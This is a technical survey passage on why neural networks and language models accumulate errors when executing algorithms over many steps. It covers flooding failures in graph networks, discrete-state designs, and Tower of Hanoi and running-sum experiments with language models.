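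Ibarz and colleagues instead controlled this growth mainly by limiting the size of each weight update and starting with smaller weights for numerical hints. They could then drop teacher forcing and train the network entirely on its own predictions. When they put teacher forcing back, scores on the larger test inputs fell significantly for the sorting algorithms and for Kruskal's spanning-tree algorithm. With one network for all 30 algorithms, teacher forcing hurt performance more than undoing any of their other improvements. They attribute the harm from teacher forcing to covariate shift.

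Teacher forcing helped, however, with simple string matching and with depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph as far as it can and then backs up. In *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) found that the network of Ibarz and colleagues was 99.8% accurate on depth-first search at 32 nodes but only 54% accurate at 96. They rewrote the hints to follow the recursive version of the algorithm and had the network record each parent as the search found it, which raised accuracy at 96 nodes to 79%. They then replaced the network's running memory with a stack, which saves the node vectors when the search goes deeper and restores them when it backs up. With this change, accuracy reached 100% at both sizes. One weaker version, with a single stack for the whole graph, scored 73% at 96 nodes with teacher forcing and 44% without it.

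The stack result suggests that some errors come from lost information rather than slightly wrong updates. To backtrack through dozens of nodes, a network needs information from much earlier in the run, and a fixed-size vector that changes at every step may no longer hold it.

### When hints lower accuracy

Mahdavi and colleagues compared training with and without hints for three processors on all 30 CLRS algorithms. Average scores on the larger test inputs were higher without hints for every processor: 60% against 51%, 57% against 52%, and 50% against 45%. Scores were higher without hints on 22, 20 and 16 of the 30 algorithms, respectively. These networks used the original training method, so teacher forcing may explain part of the difference.

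Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, made the comparison with the improved network of Ibarz and colleagues. They also tested a revised version without hints. This version keeps the extra round of computation that hint predictions normally involve but lets the network use it freely. It also drops each element's position from the input when the answer does not depend on position. The table gives scores at 64 nodes.

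| Algorithm | Hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints | No hints, revised network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dijkstra | 93.4% | 97.7% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Floyd–Warshall (all shortest paths) | 46.5% | 72.2% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 76.8% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 89.7% | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 95.2% | 68.5% | 90.7% |

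The revised network did better than the hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then added a training term for sorting. A sorting routine that only compares numbers takes the same steps on any two lists with the same relative order, such as 3, 9, 5 and 10, 80, 20, so the term rewards the network for representing both lists the same way at every step. Adding it raised the sorting score to 98.7%.

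Hint-ReLIC, a method from 2023, shows that hints can still be useful. Plain hints give the right output for each recorded step, but the network can still base that output on irrelevant features. Hint-ReLIC trains the network to predict the same hint after a change to a part of the input that the current step does not use. For instance, one step of bubble sort compares only two numbers, so changing the others should not affect the prediction.

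Training with hints can also push a network toward a procedure that suits it poorly. Insertion sort handles one number at a time, but a network that passes messages between every pair of nodes could in principle sort in one step, because each number's predecessor is the largest number below it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that their network trained without hints settled almost all its pointers in the first few steps. The network trained with hints kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, but it had trouble connecting the pointers it predicted as hints with those in its final answer.

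### A network that fits every hint and still fails

A network can fail even after fitting every hint, so low hint scores may not explain all of these failures. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, October 2026) describes such a case for breadth-first search.

The training set contained 6,000 small graphs from the SALSA-CLRS distribution. At each step, the network receives its own previous prediction of the reached set, rounded to yes or no, and a hidden vector for each node carried over from the step before. It also receives each node's number of neighbors (its degree) divided by eight. Degree is a common input in graph networks, though breadth-first search does not need it. The training was repeated 23 times with different random seeds.

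The test graphs are both deep and dense. The largest have 1,024 nodes in a chain of 64 clusters, with every node connected to the 15 others in its cluster and two connections between consecutive clusters. A search takes about 77 steps on average. There are also mazes, in which a node has about two neighbors and a search takes about 400 steps.

All 23 networks solved the mazes perfectly. On the deep, dense graphs, 17 were perfect, but the other six each followed the search exactly for a number of steps and then marked nodes as reached long before the search got to them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. On the largest graphs, the floods typically began between steps 4 and 42, depending on the network, and the networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early.

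All six networks reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. The training data could not reveal the problem because 99% of the graphs are at most five steps deep. Of the 61,200 nodes in the pool, only 156 are still unreached after step five.

#### Resetting the hidden state

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi looked for the source of the flood by setting the hidden vectors to zero every four steps during a test run, without changing the reached set. An exact breadth-first search needs only the reached set, so the reset should do no harm, and it did none to the 17 good networks. It completely repaired five of the six others. The sixth flooded too early for a reset every four steps to help. The fault was therefore in the hidden vectors and built up over several steps.

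#### Clamping the degree

Depth alone did not cause the flood, since all six networks were exact on every node in chains of 64 smaller clusters (four or eight nodes each), where a search takes about 70 to 80 steps. The larger clusters differ in their degree input. In training, this input averaged 0.62 and was at most 1.38 for 99% of nodes, with a maximum of 1.88. In the test graphs with large clusters, it was 1.88 or higher for every node.

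Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then fixed the input at 1.0 for every node during the test run, whatever the true degree. All six networks became exact, with no change to their weights. Conversely, with the input fixed at 1.9, all six flooded on the mazes they had solved perfectly. Higher values brought the flood sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9, after four at 2.5 and after two at 3.0.

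#### Counting or drifting

The hidden state could produce a delayed flood in two ways. It might count steps and mark everything as reached after a certain number, or it might drift toward "reached" only while the degree input is unusually high.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested whether a network counts steps or drifts by switching the input partway through a run. For a network that normally floods at step t*, they held the degree at a typical value for the first k steps and then restored the true value. A network that counts would flood at step t*, or right after the switch if t* had already passed. A network that drifts would make no progress toward the flood during the first k steps, so it would flood at step k + t*.

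For one network t* was 16. After 32 typical steps, its flood would come at step 33 under counting and at step 48 under drift, and it actually came at step 40. On a scale from 0 for pure drift to 1 for pure counting, all six networks scored 0.40 or less. A rule fixed in advance classified three as drifting, three as in between and none as counting. The classification was the same in a related test, which started a new run with the true degrees from hidden vectors that had already gone through k steps with typical degrees. In the in-between networks, typical inputs also move the hidden state toward the flood, but more slowly than high inputs do.

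#### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

SALSA-CLRS does not include the degree input, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained the benchmark's three networks with its own code. Among the networks that fitted 16-node graphs well, three of seven GIN networks, one of ten PGN networks and none of eight RecGNN networks flooded on the deep, dense graphs.

Each of the four networks instead starts flooding at nearly the same step on mazes as on dense graphs. That step is about 18, 28, 39 or 94, depending on the network. This looks more like counting, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not test what the hidden vectors contain. The network that floods at about step 18 also does so on 199 of the 200 Delaunay graphs they checked from the benchmark, each with 1,600 nodes. Most searches in the other released test sets are too short for such a late flood to appear.

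The benchmark's networks also have a separate problem with predicting parents. On the deepest dense graphs, nine of the ten PGN networks tracked the reached set almost perfectly, but on average the ten predicted the right parent for only 34% of nodes. Always choosing the neighbor with the lowest index would give 19%. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not investigate why the networks predicted parents so poorly. A separate decoder predicts the parents in these networks, so correct hints do not guarantee correct parents.

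### What removed the floods

The table shows how changes to the main network affected its results on two kinds of test graph. The "deep, dense" column gives the number of networks that failed on chains of 32 or 64 large clusters. The last column gives the average share of correct parents on 800-node random graphs, which have similar degrees but are only about four steps deep.

| Change | Failures on deep, dense graphs (of 23) | Correct parents on shallow, dense graphs |
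| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 58% |
| Degree input fixed at 1.0 in the test run | 0 | 100% |
| Training without the degree input | 0 | 100% |
| 200 dense graphs added to the training data | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 deep but sparse grids added to the training data | 1 | 44% |
| No hidden state carried between steps | 0 | 69% |
| No training signal passed back through the hidden state | 0 | 77% |
| Random starting values for the hidden state in training | 1 | 54% |
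| Extra training loss that starts partway through a run | 5 | 62% |

Only the three changes that dealt with the degree input fixed both kinds of graph. Changes to the hidden state could stop the late flood, but the networks still misread high degrees in the first few steps. Density in the training data mattered more than depth. Adding 2,000 dense graphs no deeper than the original ones also removed every flood, which the researchers had not expected.

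Despite the results in this table, cutting the training signal between steps is not a general remedy. The difference between six failures and none is only marginally significant, and it is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The same change also did not protect two modified designs. In one, each node summed its neighbors' vectors instead of averaging them and received no degree input. Of 23 such networks, 15 failed with ordinary training, while 10 failed with the cut signal. Some flooded, while others stalled and marked nodes too late or never. A sum grows with the number of neighbors, so it can leave the range seen in training just as the degree input does, but this did not explain all the failures.

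The study covers one algorithm and mainly one family of networks, so the failure rates may not apply to other algorithms or networks. Its practical advice, which is easy to follow, is to compare the range of every input and every sum in training with its range in the intended use, and to test on graphs that are both deep and dense.

### A shortcut in insertion sort

The flooding networks fitted the hints but got the answer wrong. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for the standard CLRS network trained on insertion sort. Over 1,000 training updates, the loss on the final answer fell quickly, while the loss on the hints hardly improved and accuracy on a typical hint stayed low throughout.

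They then applied the decoder, which normally reads the answer after the last step, after every step on 64 lists of 16 numbers. Insertion sort itself finished five lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. The network's vectors already decoded to a fully sorted list in 13 cases at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behavior, a shortcut in which the network prepares its answer as early as it can and largely ignores the prescribed steps.

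The test does not show which sorting method the network uses, and the decoder was never trained on these early vectors. The training was also short (Ibarz and colleagues used 10,000 updates), and the hints might improve with more training. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had seen a weak connection between hints and answers in fully trained networks, so short training alone is unlikely to explain the finding.

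### Accumulated error or a wrong rule

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that a network's hidden vectors can drift toward "reached" even when no wrong output feeds back. They were testing whether floods, which come after a long series of correct steps, start from accumulated error. Wrong outputs can spread in breadth-first search, because if the network wrongly marks one node, the correct rule will mark all its neighbors at the next step. To rule this out, they supplied the true reached set at every step and watched nodes that the search could not yet have influenced. With a high-degree input, the hidden vectors of these nodes still moved toward "reached", at least five times as fast as with a typical input in all six networks. In the network they examined most closely, the vectors crossed the threshold near the step where its flood normally begins.

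So these six networks learned a wrong rule for updating their hidden state. The error accumulates in the hidden vectors while every output is still correct, and a drift that is harmless over five steps can cross the threshold over fifty. The networks that passed the test may have the same flaw to a lesser degree. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi examined six of them, and five flooded once the degree input reached a value between 2.2 and 2.9.

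Mahdavi and colleagues found that a network can learn a wrong rule that fails even when the algorithm runs for no extra steps. CLRS labels each node with its position, a number between 0 and 1. A network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed on 16 nodes taken from the first quarter of a 64-node graph, where the positions run only from 0 to 0.25. Its rule evidently depended on the spacing of the positions, although only their order matters.

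The best evidence for compounding error in the strict sense comes from teacher forcing. Numerical hints grow without bound when the network is fed its own predictions, a clear case of a procedure magnifying errors. Sorting scores are also lower after training on correct hints, which suggests that wrong hints cause further mistakes in a rollout. A more direct test would be to supply correct hints during the test run and see how many errors disappear.

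For networks that sort by a shortcut, the number of steps may hardly matter. Without hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's revised network scored 90.7% when run for as many steps as insertion sort takes, which grows in proportion to the length of the list, and 91.0% when run for as many as bubble sort takes, which grows with the square of the length. The remaining difficulty is probably the longer list itself. Among 64 random numbers between 0 and 1, neighbors in the sorted order are about a quarter as far apart as among 16, so the network has to make finer comparisons than it needed in training.

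## Making the learned step exact

The networks that flooded in breadth-first search rounded their reached set after every step but not their hidden vectors, where the drift built up. A digital computer, by contrast, can run for billions of steps because its circuits restore every stored bit to an exact value at each step.

### Why restoring the state works

Suppose a memory cell stores a bit as the value 0 or 1. Each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and any value above 0.5 counts as a 1. If the circuit rounds the value after every step, a 0 turns into a 1 only when the noise in one step exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. That happens about 3 times in 10 million steps, so the chance of a flip within 100 steps is about 0.003%.

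Without rounding, the noise adds up. After 100 steps its standard deviation is 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the threshold is half a standard deviation away, so reading the cell gives the wrong bit about 31% of the time.

Rounding also increases the benefit of a better component. If the noise per step falls to 0.05, the unrounded cell takes 400 steps instead of 100 to become this unreliable. The rounded cell flips only when the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 8 × 10^(−24) per step, or roughly one flip in four million years at a billion steps per second.

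In the recursion eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + d, rounding sets L to zero for every error below the threshold. It makes larger errors worse, since a 0 that has drifted to 0.6 becomes 1. Rounding also cannot correct a wrong update rule, and it destroys information when the state includes a quantity, such as a distance, that isn't limited to a few values.

### A network with a finite list of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a graph network in which every node and every edge must be in one of a fixed list of states after each step. A step works as follows:

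1. Each node scores its neighbors and takes a message only from the one with the highest score.
2. A small network combines this message with the node's current state.
3. A final layer scores every state on the list. The node moves to the state with the highest score and keeps nothing else.

A hard choice gives training no gradient to follow, so training starts with a softened version of each choice and gradually hardens it.

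Taking only the highest-scoring neighbor's message matters on large graphs. Ordinary attention averages all the neighbors' messages, with weights proportional to the exponential of their scores. If the right neighbor's score is 5 higher than all the others, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 neighbors but only 16% among 800. An attention rule that works on small graphs therefore mixes in too much of the other neighbors' messages on large ones. Taking a single message avoids this because the highest-scoring neighbor is the same however many others there are.

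Numbers such as edge weights stay outside the rounded state. For each edge, the network receives only whether its number is the smallest (or largest) among the edges into the same node. This can affect which message the node takes but not what the message contains. To update a number, the network picks from a few fixed operations: keep it, add one, or send it along an edge and add it to the number there. In Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, the network has to learn when to add an edge's weight to the parent's distance, and ordinary arithmetic computes the node's distance from the two.

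Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this design on SALSA-CLRS graphs of at most 16 nodes. It got every node right in every test graph, including graphs of 1,600 nodes, on all six algorithms in the benchmark. On Dijkstra's algorithm with 1,600-node graphs, PGN got 84.5% of nodes right but got no graph entirely right. A single discrete network trained on all six algorithms also got every node right. Without the rounding, the same architecture did no better than the older networks.

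Because the states are finite and each node receives exactly one message, it is possible to check the network's output for every combination of state and message. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this and found that every transition matched the algorithm, which guarantees correct execution on graphs of any size. The finite set of combinations also explains why they could use teacher forcing, which had lowered sorting scores in earlier networks. Even in a new graph of 1,600 nodes, each node's state and message form a combination from that set, so covariate shift cannot arise.

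The design depends on detailed knowledge of the algorithm. Training requires the correct state at every step, and a person must choose which inputs to treat as numbers and which operations to allow on them. The number of steps in a test run also comes from the real algorithm. Because a node takes one message at a time, it cannot, for example, average its neighbors' values in one step, and some CLRS algorithms do not fit the current design. Training may also fail to find the right transitions, although a person can check whether it found them.

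Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train the network on breadth-first search without hints, but it never reached a perfect validation score. The best networks used their k node states to number the layers around the source, so they failed on nodes more than k layers away. Adding states would raise the validation score without fixing the learned rule. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore recommend using as few states as possible. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states, and a network with so few cannot number the layers.

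### Insertion sort with six states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort, after finding that the standard network took a shortcut on that task. Their network arranges the list as a chain, and each position holds a number and one of six states. The states mark roles such as the element being inserted, the element to its left, and the place where the next insertion will start.

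Suppose the list begins 2, 5, 3 and the 3 is being inserted. For each pair of neighbors, the network receives a bit that shows which number is larger. Since 5 is larger than 3, the two swap places, and the marks move one position to the left. The next comparison is between 2 and 3, which are already in order, so the insertion is over. The next insertion may start far from this comparison, so an extra node reads the whole chain and broadcasts whether the insertion has ended.

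After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. Insertion sort makes about 60 swaps on a random list of 16 and about 4,060 on a random list of 128, so the longest test lists took more than 60 times as many swaps as the training lists.

Besides using discrete states, Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to train the extra node to predict whether the insertion continues or ends. Without that training target, the network did not sort a single list, even at length 16, although it had all the information it needed. The researchers had then supplied the chain, the comparisons, the six states and a signal for the end of the loop, so the network only had to learn a small table of transitions that a programmer could write by hand. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much help such training needs than about learning to sort.

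*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a neural controller and uses a fixed rule to extract a discrete model from it. This model, a table, is the final output, and the method verifies that it agrees exactly with the target algorithm. The guarantee covers the extracted model and extends to the network only under further assumptions.

### Discarding the hidden history

A milder change is to stop carrying hidden vectors from one step to the next. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu et al., 2024) argues that the hints in CLRS already contain the algorithm's whole state, so anything else the network carries forward may add noise. The paper's ForgetNet starts each step from only the input and its own predicted hints.

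The table compares it with an otherwise identical network on inputs of 64 nodes. G-ForgetNet is a variant described below.

| Algorithm | With hidden history | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Binary search | 62.8% | 74.4% | 86.0% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
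| Quickselect | 1.5% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 73.2% | 79.0% | 82.9% |

ForgetNet did better on 23 of the 30 algorithms. Its result on depth-first search complicates the earlier finding that adding a stack fixes networks' failures on that algorithm, which suggested that they fail because they lose information. If the hints contain everything needed to backtrack, a network can succeed with no other memory, and the older network struggled at least partly because it relied on its hidden vectors.

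ForgetNet is hard to train because its predicted hints are mostly wrong early on, so every later step trains on a wrong input, and no other path carries correct information forward. On Floyd–Warshall, its training loss stayed high for longer and settled at a higher value. G-ForgetNet restores the hidden vectors but multiplies them by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty in the loss pushes the gate toward 0. On Floyd–Warshall, the gate let the hidden vectors through at first and had almost closed by the end of training. G-ForgetNet beat the original network on all 30 algorithms.

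Both versions need hints that contain the full state, because the network has nowhere else to store what they omit. Discarding history also does not make the step exact. G-ForgetNet scored above 99% on only nine algorithms. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the hidden state from their network, the floods stopped, but the network still made errors on nodes with many neighbors.

### Solving for the end state

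Many algorithms stop at a state that another step would not change. Once a shortest-path algorithm has found the shortest paths, for example, running it again leaves them as they are. Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, use this property to avoid imitating the steps at all. If P is the network's update, x the input and h the hidden vectors, their method looks for a solution of

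h = P(h, x)

A standard equation solver finds this fixed point by using several past values of h to estimate where the sequence is heading. It stops when one more update would change h by less than a set tolerance. The training data contain only inputs and final answers, without hints or step counts.

An intermediate error doesn't change the final result if the solver still reaches the same fixed point, as in Newton's method. The table gives scores at 64 nodes for the fixed-point method and for a step-by-step network that also trained without hints but ran for the correct number of steps in training.

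| Algorithm | Step by step | Fixed point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths) | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Depth-first search | 16.9% | 40.6% |
| Insertion sort | 27.1% | 86.9% |
| Binary search | 94.7% | 59.0% |
| Average of ten algorithms | 71.4% | 75.4% |

On sorting, the fixed-point network was also about 22 times faster, so it evidently wasn't following insertion sort step by step. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the poor result on binary search to overfitting to how the benchmark presents the task. Adding a training term that keeps the solver's states close to those of a step-by-step network raised the score to 77%.

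The method suits users who want the answer and do not care how the network reaches it. It produces no intermediate states to check against the algorithm's, and it cannot imitate a procedure that has no end state, such as a controller that must keep acting. If training has produced the wrong update, the solver will converge to that update's fixed point just as reliably, so convergence does not show that the answer is correct.

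### Overthinking

The looped networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues built could solve longer strings when they ran for extra iterations. But Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that the accuracy of such networks rose and then collapsed as they ran for far more iterations than in training. They call this overthinking.

The main remedy in "End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks" is a recall connection, which feeds the original problem into the network's repeated block at every iteration. Older networks received the problem only at the start, so they could not recover any part of it that later iterations distorted. With recall, each iteration can use the original problem, just as each step of Newton's method for the square root of a uses a.

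They also added a training term, the progressive loss, which works as follows:

1. Run the network for a random number of iterations, n, without computing gradients.
2. Treat the result as a new starting point and run a random number of further iterations, k.
3. Train the network to give the right answer at the end of those k iterations.

Training therefore teaches the network to improve partial solutions, including flawed ones. Because n varies, the network also cannot rely on the iteration count, for example by learning an operation that it applies only on the fifth iteration.

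Bansal and colleagues trained networks to compute running sums modulo two on 32-bit strings, using at most 30 iterations, and tested them on 512-bit strings. The original design solved none of the long strings. With both changes, the network solved 97% of them after about 200 iterations. With recall alone, it reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many iterations.

After training on 9 × 9 mazes, networks without recall failed on 59 × 59 mazes. Networks with recall solved 83% of them, and adding the progressive loss raised this to 97%. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201. In 20 of the 26 they failed, only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong.

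Other tests show that these networks do correct errors. When the researchers set all the internal values to zero after the network had solved a maze, it solved the maze again. When they replaced the internal values with those from a different maze, the network returned to the solution for the maze in its input. The change from one iteration to the next also shrank over time, while in networks without recall it exploded.

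Recall works only if the whole problem stays available and determines the answer. A network that adds numbers as they arrive and then discards them cannot reread them. Networks with recall, like the fixed-point method, train on final answers, so their training does not specify the intermediate steps. The progressive loss hardly reduced the floods that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied, so it does not work in every case either.

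### Writing out the whole state

A transformer that writes its steps as text already rounds its state, because each token is one symbol from a fixed list. The remaining difficulty is finding the right symbols as the text grows. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou et al., 2024) addresses this by having the model write out the complete state at every step.

The idea comes from the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Since a step changes only one cell, each new tape is almost a copy of the last. In the version for addition, 4324 + 139 begins with these lines:

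432e+13j (1,3)

43c+1d (0,63)

The letters stand for the digits now being added, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on. In the first line, e and j are 4 and 9, which add up to 3 with a carry of 1. In the second, c and d are 2 and 3, which make 6 with the carry. Each line contains everything needed to write the next, so the model can drop older text from its input.

Hou and colleagues combined this format with a way of encoding position that helps transformers copy long texts. Some parts of the model use only the last few tokens, while others can use all the preceding tokens but receive no information about position. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model got 98% of 100-digit additions right, and 97% of multiplications of a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number. A 100-digit addition takes roughly 16,000 tokens in this format, so 98% accuracy corresponds to about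 one wrong token in 800,000 under the constant-error-rate formula.

The evidence for the "universal" in the title is weaker. Hou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but this test covered only a single step. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could still accumulate over a full run.

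The format also requires a lot of text, because the length grows with the number of steps multiplied by the size of the state. Repetition is another problem. In the construction that Hou and colleagues analyze, the model keeps its place while copying by matching the last few tokens against the previous line, so the match is ambiguous if the same few tokens occur twice, as they would in 7,000,000,000. Their proof therefore excludes inputs and tapes with such repeats, and their arithmetic tests used random digits, in which long repeats are rare.

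*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that avoids the copying. Each cell gets a unique marker, and the model records only the changes, giving the old and new values. Transformers are unreliable at finding a cell's latest entry in a long text, but with this format the model can work out the cell's value by counting its changes instead. If a cell started at 0 and its entries are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now holds 1.

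Under an idealized model of training, a transformer can provably learn to simulate any Turing machine by recording changes, and continue correctly on longer runs. The text it writes grows only in proportion to the number of steps plus the length of the input. With a fixed set of symbols, by contrast, the same theory guarantees length generalization only for problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however much the model writes. In experiments, small transformers trained on lengths up to 30 could track whether a count was odd or even at twice that length when they recorded changes, but not when they used an ordinary written format.

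The proof needs an unlimited supply of markers, though a real model needs only enough for its maximum input length. Kraus and colleagues also point out that the cells and changes can be hard to identify in a real-world task. Another drawback for long runs is that the current state exists only as a sum over the whole record, so a wrong entry affects every later count for that cell.

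## Language models carrying out a given procedure

The networks in the last two sections each learned a procedure from examples. A general-purpose language model can instead carry out a procedure given in its prompt, with no further training. Each number or move it writes becomes part of its input, so its runs are rollouts too, and they also tend to go wrong as they get longer.

### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

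In June 2025, researchers at Apple set off a public argument about how well language models carry out a given procedure. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles. These models learn through reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists.

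Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero on larger puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

The chance of a wrong move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle as well as on how many moves the model has made. A constant error rate does not fit these results. If each move succeeded with probability 0.998, a model would solve 94% of five-disk puzzles, 60% of eight-disk puzzles and 13% of ten-disk puzzles. Its first mistake on a long puzzle would typically come around move 350, but with eight disks it came around move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

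*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised three objections. First, the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, enough for only 12 or 13 disks at about 10 tokens per move. Lawsen attributed the collapse at smaller sizes to models deliberately cutting long lists of moves short, and quoted an output in which a model wrote that it was doing so. Second, the larger versions of River Crossing, another of the puzzles, had six or more pairs of people sharing a boat for three and could not be solved. Third, several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, though there were few trials.

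In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the unsolvable crossings, and the collapse remained. They pointed out that the first wrong move came long before the end of the list of moves. This answers the point about length well, because a model that stops early produces a short list, not an illegal move. They also turned off random token sampling in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It then failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with sampling, so unlucky sampling was not the main cause. Lawsen's program test shows that the models know the algorithm, but in that test a computer carries it out.

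In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened the output by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 trips, but did badly with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those small puzzles allow very few workable plans, so the model probably failed at planning.

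For Hanoi, there is better evidence that models fail at execution, meaning carrying out steps they already know. Sinha and colleagues note that models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed most of the planning. Their prompt told the model to choose the disk for each move by writing the move number in binary and finding its last 1. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is the third digit from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

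Newer models show the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found sharp drops in accuracy beyond a certain size. They take an abrupt drop as a sign that models use rough heuristics, since a real algorithm should degrade gradually. For Hanoi this inference is weak. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant 1% error rate takes the success rate from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight. (A later section describes a system that solved a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by checking each step.)

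### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a dictionary task that requires no planning, in which the model keeps a running sum of the values of words. The dictionary has 100 words with values between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn and replies without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers ran the task 100 times on each of several open models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion).

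All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the constant-error-rate formula, a 50% horizon of 15 turns corresponds to 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below the model's first-turn accuracy. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no knowledge beyond the prompt.

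The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total. It fell much faster in the full task, where they had to look up the numbers as well, so most of the difficulty seems to come from doing both at once.

### Errors planted in the history

As a run continues, the model's input gets longer and contains more of its own mistakes, and either change could lower its accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so differences in accuracy come from the errors.

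With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of context length. This effect shrank as models got larger and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Increasing model size alone did not remove this second effect, called self-conditioning, which appeared in the largest models too.

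Step accuracy measures only whether the model correctly updates its last reported total, so the decline is not simply old mistakes being carried forward. This scoring could penalize a model for returning to the true total after an error, but that is unlikely to explain much of the decline. Without written working, even the large models could not reliably chain more than about six lookups and additions in one reply, and recomputing the total from zero would take 100.

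Other experiments find similar effects in tasks besides running sums. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how much of a model's own earlier text was correct and found that this strongly affected its later accuracy, beyond the effect of length. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can mislead models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, even on problems they otherwise answer confidently.

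Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating their own mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because deciding which steps were wrong, and why, takes judgment. They may also include agents that repeated a mistake only because they found no better action.

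### Why reasoning might help

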